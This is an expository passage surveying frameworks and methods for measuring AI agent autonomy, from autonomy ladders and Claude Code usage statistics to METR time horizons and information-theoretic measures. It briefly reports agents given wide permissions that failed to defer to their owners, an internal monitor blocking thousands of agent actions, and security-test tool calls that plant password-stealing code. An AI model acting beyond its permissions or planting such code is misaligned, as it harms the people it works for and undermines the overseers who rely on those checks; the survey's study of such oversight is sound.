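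*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) grades systems by how much control they have. An L0 system follows a fixed routine, like a factory arm that keeps moving when the part is missing. An L1 system supports what a person does, like a grammar checker that changes nothing without approval. An L2 system acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks. Mirsky's example is a robot vacuum that maps and cleans a room but needs help with new obstacles.

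At L3 the agent must also decide when to return control. Mirsky imagines a surgical robot that stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 agent has full autonomy within constraints, and a person can override it. An L5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions and may generate and revise its own goals, so this level adds goal autonomy to operational autonomy.

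### One coding agent under two settings

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "fix the login bug" under two different settings. Under the first, the agent asks for approval before every action. Under the second, it works without asking for approval until the tests pass, though the user can still interrupt it and type a message. The model, tools and project are the same in both cases. The table shows where the agent falls on each ladder, judged from the ladder's wording.

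| Ladder | Every action approved | No action approved |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.2 if the approvals count, A.3 if only ability does | A.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | 4, since the agent drives and the user gives feedback | 5 if it knows when to consult people, otherwise unclear |
| Feng and colleagues | L1 by the approval rule, L4 by who does the planning | L4, since the user can still step in |
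| Mirsky | L1 | L2, or L3 if it hands back control when it should |

The first setting is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale because they list approval before actions among the controls an L1 agent must have, and approval of consequential actions among those for L4. But an L1 user also does the planning, which this user doesn't. Turning approvals off therefore raises the agent by three levels if the rater starts from the approvals, but by none if the rater starts from the planning. Based on releases and demonstrations up to June 2025, Feng and colleagues put the coding agents SWE-agent and Devin at L4 and GitHub's Copilot agent at L3.

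Morris and colleagues' scale has a similar problem at level 2, which they describe as an agent doing substantial work only when a person calls on it. The agent fits that description because someone had to type "fix the login bug", but so does almost any agent that takes requests, however little the user does afterwards.

A larger disagreement concerns asking for help. Suppose the agent, with approvals off, learns to stop and return the job to the user when the bug involves an encryption scheme it doesn't understand. On Mirsky's ladder, it rises from L2 to L3. On Feng and colleagues' ladder, the same behaviour keeps it out of L5, the "fully autonomous" level, where an agent works around every obstacle and has no means of consulting anyone. Morris and colleagues also call their top level, level 5, "fully autonomous", but they assume that an AI at that level knows when to consult people, even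 though it acts without continuous oversight.

A simpler scale from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, avoids most of these problems because it grades systems only by who authorises an action. In Lassiter and Bent's summary, the system may only recommend, may act if a person approves, may act unless a person stops it, or may act with no human involvement. The coding agent is at the second grade under the first setting. Under the other setting, it is at the third grade if someone is watching and the fourth if nobody is. The scale is clear, but it doesn't cover who made the plan or how well the agent carries it out.

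### Does autonomy follow from capability?

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and argue that developers can choose it separately from capability. Their main argument is a research example in which the model, tools, computer and request stay the same at all five levels and only the user's role changes. Greater capability also need not bring greater autonomy, since an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one with many tools may keep stopping for feedback.

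They present this as a correction to earlier frameworks, which in their view suggest that powerful capabilities belong only at the higher levels. One of these is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), in which Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues tie higher levels to less input from users and less code written by developers, and conclude that people give up more control as a system becomes more autonomous. The criticism is only partly fair to the other framework, in which Morris and colleagues write that growing capabilities "unlock new interaction paradigms, but do not determine them", and that a lower level may be preferable even when a higher one is available. A learner driver, for example, may need a car with no automation.

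Morris and colleagues claim that a level of autonomy works well only if the AI is capable enough for it. For instance, they expect the expert role to succeed with an AI that performs at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They add that the top three levels may work well only if the AI also has skills such as learning when to ask for help and modelling what other people think.

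A user can easily set a coding agent to ask about everything or about nothing. Getting it to ask only when the answer matters is much harder. The user can list actions that need approval, such as deleting files, but only those she thinks of in advance. The agent has to judge for itself whether any other action is consequential, and Feng and colleagues count doing so reliably among the open questions for L4. The middle levels of their scale therefore depend on the agent's capability, even if the lowest and highest levels don't.

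*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes agents that had wide permissions but lacked this kind of judgement. They had email accounts and unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines, yet the paper places them at Mirsky's L2. They could send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. L3 requires an agent to monitor its own limits and start the handover itself, so getting stuck and waiting was not enough. Mirsky co-authored the paper, so the placement probably reflects what she meant by the levels, but it doesn't show that independent raters would agree.

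Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose using two scales. The authors work at the oil company ExxonMobil, and they compare agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need a manager's signature. Capability runs from C1, for a model that recognises patterns when called, to C5, for a system that could run a whole operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5 (unrelated to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels), with these descriptions of the person's part:

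| Level | Person's part | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | Carry out a bounded task when called |
| A2 | Instructions on | Advise, while people do everything |
| A3 | Eyes on | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or some other safeguard |
| A4 | Mind on | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
| A5 | Mind off | Make and carry out decisions within a policy set beforehand |

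Reviewers first rate the system's capability, which sets the highest level of permission it can be given. They then choose a level, up to that maximum, at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before deploying it.

Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable enough for A4 but runs at A3, because a bad repair could corrupt data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. Its capability is C3, which would allow A3, but it may only advise, because a mistake in sizing equipment can't be undone once the equipment is in the well. These cases show that a company can rate capability and autonomy separately in practice. They don't show that doing so prevents accidents, and Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much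 ratings vary to later work.

The cap also seems too strict for simple machines. A thermostat could hardly rate above C1, which would limit it to A1, where a system acts only when a person calls it. Yet thermostats run safely unattended, because how much capability a system needs to act safely on its own depends on its job. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table of caps doesn't allow for this.

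Papers also differ on where reversibility belongs. Zheng and colleagues include it in A3, with the example of a coding agent whose changes go into a version-control system, so people can restore the earlier code. Such an agent could therefore remain at A3 with approvals off if someone supervises it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts Feng and colleagues' levels for autonomy but puts reversibility on a separate scale of "agency", meaning how much an agent's tools let it do. Its reason is that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. This seems right, since approving the deletion of a database that has no backup doesn't make the data recoverable.

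What an agent is permitted to do without approval is a design choice, and Feng and colleagues are right that no benchmark score can determine it. But how far the agent gets without human help is only partly a design choice. Even if a developer removes every approval prompt, the agent may still need a person's help twice an hour.

### What a rater would need to see

None of the four ladders comes with a measurement that anyone could simply read off a running agent. Each leaves something hidden.

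| Ladder | What is hard to observe | What a rater would need |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | The full set of tasks, of which the agent does some share | An agreed list of tasks and a record of who did each |
| Morris and colleagues | Who is really driving the work | Transcripts showing who proposed each goal and step, and cases where the AI should have consulted someone |
| Feng and colleagues | Whether the user's involvement is real | The controls on offer, every request to the user, and how carefully she considered it |
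| Mirsky | Whether the agent knows its own limits | Tasks on both sides of those limits, and a record of when it handed back control |

Feng and colleagues suggest a procedure called assisted evaluation. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user offers approvals and rejections, which is L4 help. If that isn't enough, the user adds feedback, and continues to give more help at each lower level until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined from a log of the help it needed. They propose that an outside body could run these tests and issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer who added a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

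This procedure is hard to reconcile with their claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because the amount of help an agent needs depends on how good it is and how hard the tasks are. The coding agent that must ask before every action fails when run alone because it stalls at the first prompt. Once a user approves its requests, it may pass everything, which suggests L4, although the approval rule places it at L1. A poor agent designed never to ask would also fail alone, so it would rate lower or get no rating, despite being built to run without a user. The test is still useful, but it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not how much user involvement its designers chose.

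An agent's certified level also does not directly indicate its risk. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. The L5 agent would appear more dangerous on a safety test that measures only unaided success, though in practice the two pose similar risks.

Mirsky's L3 needs a different test, because a run in which nothing goes wrong doesn't show whether the agent hands back control when it should. Suppose a coding agent gets 100 tasks, 20 of which it can't do. It hands back 15 of those 20, along with 10 of the 80 it could have done. It has missed a quarter of the handovers it should have made, and has needlessly handed back one in eight of the tasks it could do. An agent that handed back all 100 would miss no handovers but would complete no tasks. Mirsky sets no acceptable rate for either kind of error, so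 two raters with the same results could disagree about whether the agent had reached L3.

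## How is the autonomy of software agents measured in practice?

Ratings on the ladders depend heavily on the rater's judgment, but running agents also produce records. A coding agent's log shows when it started and stopped work and whether the user corrected it in between. Researchers have also tested agents on long tasks without human help, read their code without running them, and asked other AI models to rate them. Some of these methods measure operational autonomy, while others measure capability or permission, even when the results are called autonomy.

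### How long an agent works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records from the company, which makes the Claude models. In the records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, researchers can follow a whole session from request to result. The records from the public API, through which customers' programs call Claude, cover thousands of customers and many kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same job. For the API data, it therefore examines single tool calls, which are requests by the model to do something, such as run a command or send a message.

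For Claude Code, the study measures the length of a turn, from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

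Both reasons concern the users, so the figure can change even if the agent stays the same. The figure also depends on the agent's speed. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, that generates output 2.5 times as fast. If the agent spent all of a 45-minute turn generating output, fast mode would cut the turn to 18 minutes, although the agent would do the same work with the same freedom. Dividing a job among several sub-agents that run at once also shortens the turn. A slow agent scores higher, and a hung agent keeps adding to its working time until someone notices. In 17% of interruptions, the user's reason was that Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

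### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Users also interrupted more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns among those with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

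People who trust the agent more also interrupt it more. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. A new user who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she seldom needs to interrupt. On this account, an experienced user stops approving each action but keeps watching. She may let the agent edit ten files in a row, interrupting only when it goes wrong.

That is plausible, but an interruption rate per turn is hard to interpret because longer turns leave more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption in any given minute stayed the same, making turns 1.8 times as long would alone raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. The 91% of turns without an interruption could include some that the user watched closely and some that ran while the user was away.

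Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. This is somewhat relevant to Mirsky's L3, which requires an agent to know when to return control, but Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

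### Scores for single actions

For the public API, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for autonomy. A higher autonomy score means that the agent appears to be operating more independently rather than following explicit instructions. The researchers then grouped similar actions and averaged the scores.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
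| Routine checks on whether a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records on request | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

The routine checks scored as more autonomous than the trading because, like the thermostat, they run unattended on an undemanding job. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement rather than fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for measuring how autonomous any one action is. Some of the actions may not have been real. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades went through, and it believes that many of the riskiest actions, such as planting code to steal passwords, were security tests.

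Claude also judged that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. When researchers checked samples, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes wrongly judged that someone was, which makes these figures too high. A customer may also have staff who review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, which would make the figures too low. The sample counts calls, not agents, so a coding agent that edits 200 files counts at least 200 times. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls.

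### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

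This measure is closer than working time to what Feng and colleagues' scale grades, because it separates users who plan from users who only approve. It is also unaffected by the model's speed. However, the result varies with how finely the classifier divides the work, and choosing a file name counts as much as choosing a database.

The study also counts how many actions, such as reading a file or running a command, the agent takes after each prompt. The average was around ten, but some prompts led to over 100. When users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn, compared with about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions. A typical prompt from a novice at the task led to about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. This gap remained among sessions with the same kind of work, task value and model family, so how autonomously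 an agent works depends partly on the person instructing it. The study leaves out sessions in which Claude Code runs without an interactive user, which make up a substantial share of its use and probably include some of its most autonomous work.

### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes a figure that people often quote as evidence of autonomy. It gives a model a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and grades the difficulty of each task by how long it takes a person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

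*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* is how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. Suppose that *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 1. The model's chance on a 10-hour task is then 80%, so a user who needs that much reliability can only give it jobs a quarter as long.

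The hours in a model's time horizon refer to how long a human would take to do the task. A model with a 40-hour horizon may finish a 40-hour task in one hour, or it may run overnight and still fail.

METR's earlier tasks were too short to measure the strongest models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

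The update made longer time horizons measurable by adding longer tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the human completion times for these tasks as estimates. Where nobody has timed a person on a task, the accuracy of a horizon based on it depends on the estimate. Outside testers may also have little time to run long tasks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and used five tasks to test its capabilities.

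The exponential trend comes only from tasks with answers that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. "A working week" therefore refers only to checkable tasks, while a person's working week usually includes plenty of work that a program can't check.

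Even an accurate time horizon would measure only what a model can do alone, not its operational autonomy, which is how far people let it work alone. Nobody intervenes during the test, and the model has the permissions it needs. A coding agent that asks before every command would therefore have the same horizon as a copy that never asks, provided that METR tests both with approvals off. The two measures are easy to confuse. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares several autonomy scales in a table that puts tasks of a week or a month at level 5, in the same row as a car that can drive anywhere. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra would be near the top of the scale even in a product that required approval for every action.

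### Does granted autonomy lag behind capability?

Anthropic argues that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. As evidence, it notes that the longest turns grew smoothly from autumn to early January. If their length depended only on capability, it should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, whose success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Finally, the study compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of nearly five hours, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes.

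The comparison with METR is weak evidence because METR's figure is human working time and Anthropic's is elapsed time, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. An agent with every permission might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, which would leave no overhang. The staff figures show that people intervened less as results improved, but a better model alone would explain that. The smooth growth is better evidence because it suggests that users were giving more freedom to models they already had, though the product was also improving from day to day. A more direct test would give the same agent the same tasks with different amounts of freedom and check whether more freedom made the results worse.

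Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on usage inside OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of task that AI can manage in real research. He reports that, on OpenAI's internal work, the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He blames the overstatement on the need for tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ones. If he is right, some of the apparent overhang is a lack of capability on ordinary work, and users have good reason to keep a close watch.

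*Agents of Chaos* describes the opposite gap, in which agents had permission to do much more than they had the judgement to do safely. The claim of an overhang is most believable for coding, where tests catch many mistakes and people can undo most changes. There is much less evidence for it elsewhere.

### Reading the code without running the agent

Usage records exist only after people have started using an agent. Cihon and colleagues propose inspecting the code around the language model, which can be done earlier. This code determines what tools the model has and when it must consult someone. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers looked for particular settings in the code and scored five attributes, each at one of three levels. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree only as often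 as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Sealed off, with limits on internet, memory or computing power | Open access to the internet and its own machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on the number of steps | 3 | 0.67 |
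| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

Overall agreement was 0.64, which the paper calls substantial, but agreement on actions was poor. Developers can add their own tools or a second framework, which a rater who looks only at the AutoGen settings may miss.

An agent can score high on some of the five attributes and low on others. The application GPT-Academic always consults the user, but it can run any code, has open access to its machine and has no limit on steps. A single total would place it somewhere in the middle and hide this contrast. The first two attributes concern how much an agent could affect rather than how independently it acts, so they fit the method's aim of assessing risk better than operational autonomy.

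Code inspection suits the coding agent with two approval settings, because a rater can read the setting directly. In AutoGen, the setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent set to "always" asks for input after every step, then either waits indefinitely or, if the developer has supplied an automatic reply, carries on after a delay. These two behaviours correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ladder, and a rater who reads only this setting would miss the difference. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval for every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways of finding information. A rater inspecting the code cannot answer this without also considering what each approval covers.

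The method is inexpensive and doesn't require running a possibly dangerous program. It suits open-source software and companies willing to show their code. It can't show whether users read what they approve, or how the agent responds when a website changes during use. The settings mostly record what the agent is permitted to do, so a badly designed agent that never asks for help gets the same score as a well-designed one.

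### How much of its own research does Claude lead?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its own models do. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the upper levels:

- **AL3, "collaborates":** the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
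- **AL4, "leads":** the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5, fully autonomous:** the AI finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without a person.

By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. AL5, the top level, requires the AI to choose the problem as well as work without supervision, so it involves some goal autonomy.

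IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks found in its internal records of July 2026, including Slack messages. The tasks were sorted into 542 categories at several degrees of detail, 378 of them at the finest. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

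Anthropic's own models supplied both the evidence and the grade. A second model may catch some of the first one's errors, but two versions of Claude could both miss the same things, such as decisions people made in person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of AI systems evaluating AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A slightly more generous reading of "supervision" (AL4) could also move a large share of the work out of "close direction" (AL3).

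The same publication describes how the company oversees its agents. About 30,000 were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it examined over a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. Another system reviews records afterwards and refers about 50 cases a week to people. Many of the agents' actions also belong to tasks that a member of staff set, directs and will check, which is why the index places none of the work at AL5. Counting only the cases referred to people would miss this supervision and make the agents appear almost wholly autonomous.

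Outsiders have been able to confirm only the general picture. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that they were told research there advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. This is consistent with a score of zero at AL5 but doesn't test the 26%. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted in a statement that this makes METR's work harder to check, and said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

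The table compares the measures, including who is in a position to collect each one.

| Measure | What it observes | Who can collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a turn | Time between the agent's start and its next stop | The company that runs the product | A faster model scores lower and a hung one higher |
| Automatic approval | Permission the user has granted | The company that runs the product | The user may still be watching every step |
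| Interruptions per turn | How often the user steps in | The company that runs the product | Longer turns leave more time to interrupt, and silence may mean that nobody is watching |
| Autonomy scores for tool calls | How independent each action looks to a model | The company that serves the model | The scores have no fixed criteria, and later human review is invisible |
| Shares of decisions | Who plans the work and who carries it out | Anyone with full transcripts | Trivial and important decisions count equally |
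| Time horizon | Difficulty of the tasks a model completes alone | Testers with access to the model and human times for the tasks | It measures capability, mostly on checkable tasks |
| Code inspection | Tools, limits and approval settings | Anyone with the source code | It misses behaviour, and custom tools are easy to overlook |
| Research automation index | Share of a company's research at each level | The company itself | The company's own models do the rating, and the levels have soft boundaries |

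## Can autonomy be measured without counting human interventions?

Nearly every measure so far has involved people, either as supervisors who might intervene or as the standard for how hard a task is. Such measures don't help with a bacterium, which has no supervisor. Yet a bacterium swimming in a pond seems more autonomous than a speck of dust drifting in the same water, because its path depends on what is happening inside the cell as well as on the current.

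Some researchers therefore treat autonomy as a relation between a system and its surroundings, whether or not those include a person. Collier, in *What is Autonomy?*, treats it as a matter of degree that depends on how the system is organised and how it interacts with its environment. On this view, autonomy is self-determination, and a user's instruction to a coding agent is one more outside influence, like a red light for a taxi.

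### Two measures in bits

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost proposed a way to put a number on self-determination in *Autonomy* (2008), though they described it as tentative. It relies on entropy, which measures uncertainty. If a variable *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy in bits is

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* that remains, on average, once we know another variable *Y*. The mutual information between them is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

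*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

Now let *S* be a system's present state, *S*′ its next state and *E* the present state of its surroundings. The proposal contains two measures, which differ in whether we take the surroundings into account:

- conditioned: *A*<sub>c</sub> = *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*) = *H*(*S*′ | *E*) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*, *E*)
- unconditioned: *A*<sub>u</sub> = *I*(*S*′; *S*) = *H*(*S*′) − *H*(*S*′ | *S*)

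The conditioned measure is how much knowing a system's present state improves a prediction of its next state when the surroundings are already known. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend it when the system can't influence its surroundings, and the unconditioned measure when the system fully controls them. Suppose a coding agent writes a to-do list in a file and then follows it. Anyone who reads the file can predict the agent's next step, so the agent scores low on the conditioned measure, even though it wrote the list.

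### Four lamps

Four one-bit systems show how the measures behave. Each is a lamp with a button and is equally likely to start on or off. Every second, a coin toss determines whether someone presses the button.

- The first lamp copies its input: it is on after a press and off otherwise.
- The second has a disconnected button, so it keeps its state.
- The third has a loose wire and comes on or goes off at random.
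- The fourth flips with each press, from on to off or from off to on.

| Lamp | Uncertainty about the next state, knowing the button | Uncertainty, knowing the button and the present state | Conditioned measure | Unconditioned measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps its state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips when pressed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The copying lamp scores 0 because the button fully determines its next state. The random lamp also scores 0, because its present state has no influence on its next one. The button doesn't control the random lamp either, a property that *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls non-heteronomy. Randomness therefore makes a system independent of its surroundings without making it self-determining.

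If we know that someone pressed the flipping lamp's button, the lamp's present state determines its next state, so the conditioned score is 1 bit. If we don't know whether someone pressed the button, a lamp that is on now is equally likely to be on or off a second later, so the unconditioned score is 0. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) calls such a case synergistic because the system and its surroundings determine the next state only in combination. Neither score is simply the right one, but the original proposal warns against using the conditioned measure here because the result can't be credited to the lamp or the button alone.

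One solution is to divide the information more finely. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues, 2022) splits the information about a system's next state into four parts: what only the system's current state reveals (its unique information), what only the surroundings reveal (their unique information), what either would reveal (shared information), and what only the two together reveal (synergy). The conditioned measure is the system's unique information plus the synergy, and the unconditioned measure is the system's unique information plus the shared information. This division distinguishes the lamp that keeps its state, which has 1 bit of unique information, from the flipping lamp, which has 1 bit of synergy. Researchers have not yet agreed on a general way to calculate these parts.

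Ingel and colleagues tracked the parts while training agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. One agent collected food on a five-by-five grid, and another had to memorise and repeat a sequence of actions. Some of the parts correlated strongly with the agents' reward and with their behaviour when the researchers disturbed their observations. The breakdown is therefore useful for diagnosis, since two agents with the same reward may rely on memory to different degrees.

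### How much memory should count?

A simple thermostat is much like the copying lamp, but many real thermostats have a gap between their two switching points. Suppose one turns the heating on below 19 degrees, turns it off above 21, and leaves it unchanged in between. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each temperature reading is independent of the last, with a quarter of readings too cold, a quarter too warm and half in the gap. The thermostat's previous state then determines whether the heating is on half the time, so its conditioned score is 0.5 bits.

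This score falls as we include more past readings. If the heating is on while the temperature is in the gap, it is only because the last reading outside the gap was cold. Someone who knows the last two readings can usually work out whether the heating is on, so the score drops to 0.25 bits. With the last four readings it is about 0.06 bits, and with a long enough record it is practically zero.

The same thing happens to more sophisticated systems. Everything in a coding agent's log comes from the user's request, the results of its commands, or the language model's output, which usually involves some random choices. With a complete record of the inputs, only those random choices count as the agent's own contribution. If a developer removed the randomness, the agent would score 0 even if it had spent an hour working out a plan.

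Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, notes this problem and argues against discounting memory altogether, because memory lets a system respond to more than its immediate surroundings. That seems right for most practical purposes. A short record shows whether the agent depends on its immediate surroundings. Using a complete record comes close to testing whether anything in the agent lacks an outside cause, which is more a question about free will than about machines.

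Albantakis also tested the measures on simulated agents whose small networks had evolved to follow a path with symbols marking left and right turns. In the easiest condition, each symbol always had the same meaning. In two harder ones, the meanings changed from trial to trial, so an agent could benefit from working them out and remembering them. Of 150 evolved agents, 97 completed every training path. Their scores conditioned on the last four sensor readings were close to 0 in the easiest condition and about 1 bit in the harder ones, probably because the agents stored which symbol meant left and which meant right.

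Within each condition, agents with very different wiring had almost the same score, so the score seemed to reflect the task more than the agent. Albantakis then calculated a causal version of the score, which uses what happens when an experimenter puts the system into each possible state, including states that don't occur in normal use. The causal score varied considerably between agents doing the same task.

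A causal test also helps when influence runs both ways. If a taxi and a cyclist keep pace with each other, a recording can't show who is following whom, but changing the speed of one and watching the other can. However, a full causal measure requires knowing how every part affects the others, which is rarely possible for a machine the size of a taxi.

Albantakis concludes that two systems with equivalent behaviour may differ widely in autonomy. This is hard to accept if autonomy is supposed to describe what a machine does, but less so if the two machines have only behaved alike so far, since their internal differences may make them behave differently in a new situation.

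### Predicting a system from its own past

*Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling* (Seth, 2007) took a more statistical approach, which Seth developed further in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). Granger causality, a technique from economics, tests whether one series of measurements helps to predict another. Seth's measure, G-autonomy, applies this test to a system's own history.

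The analyst first predicts the system's next value from the past of its surroundings. She then adds the system's own past and checks how much the prediction improves. A standard way to express the improvement is the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances, which are the average squared errors:

*G* = ln(error variance without the system's past / error variance with it).

Suppose someone predicts a taxi's speed from the traffic lights and the car in front, with an error variance of 4. If adding the taxi's own recent speeds cuts the variance to 1, *G* is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the taxi's past speeds don't improve the prediction, *G* is 0. In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation raised *G*. In the same year, Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) extended Granger causality to groups of variables and proposed a corresponding reformulation of G-autonomy.

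The measure is practical because it requires only recordings of quantities such as speed or temperature, not a list of the system's possible states. But ordinary regression fits only straight-line effects, so it misses synergy. The flipping lamp would score 0 because its present state makes no difference to its next one when averaged over presses and non-presses.

A bigger problem is that the motion of anything heavy is predictable from its own past. A lorry rolling downhill without a driver would score well, because its speed a moment ago closely predicts its speed now. For the same reason, the taxi will look more autonomous if we record its speed ten times a second than if we record it every ten minutes.

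### What an agent could change

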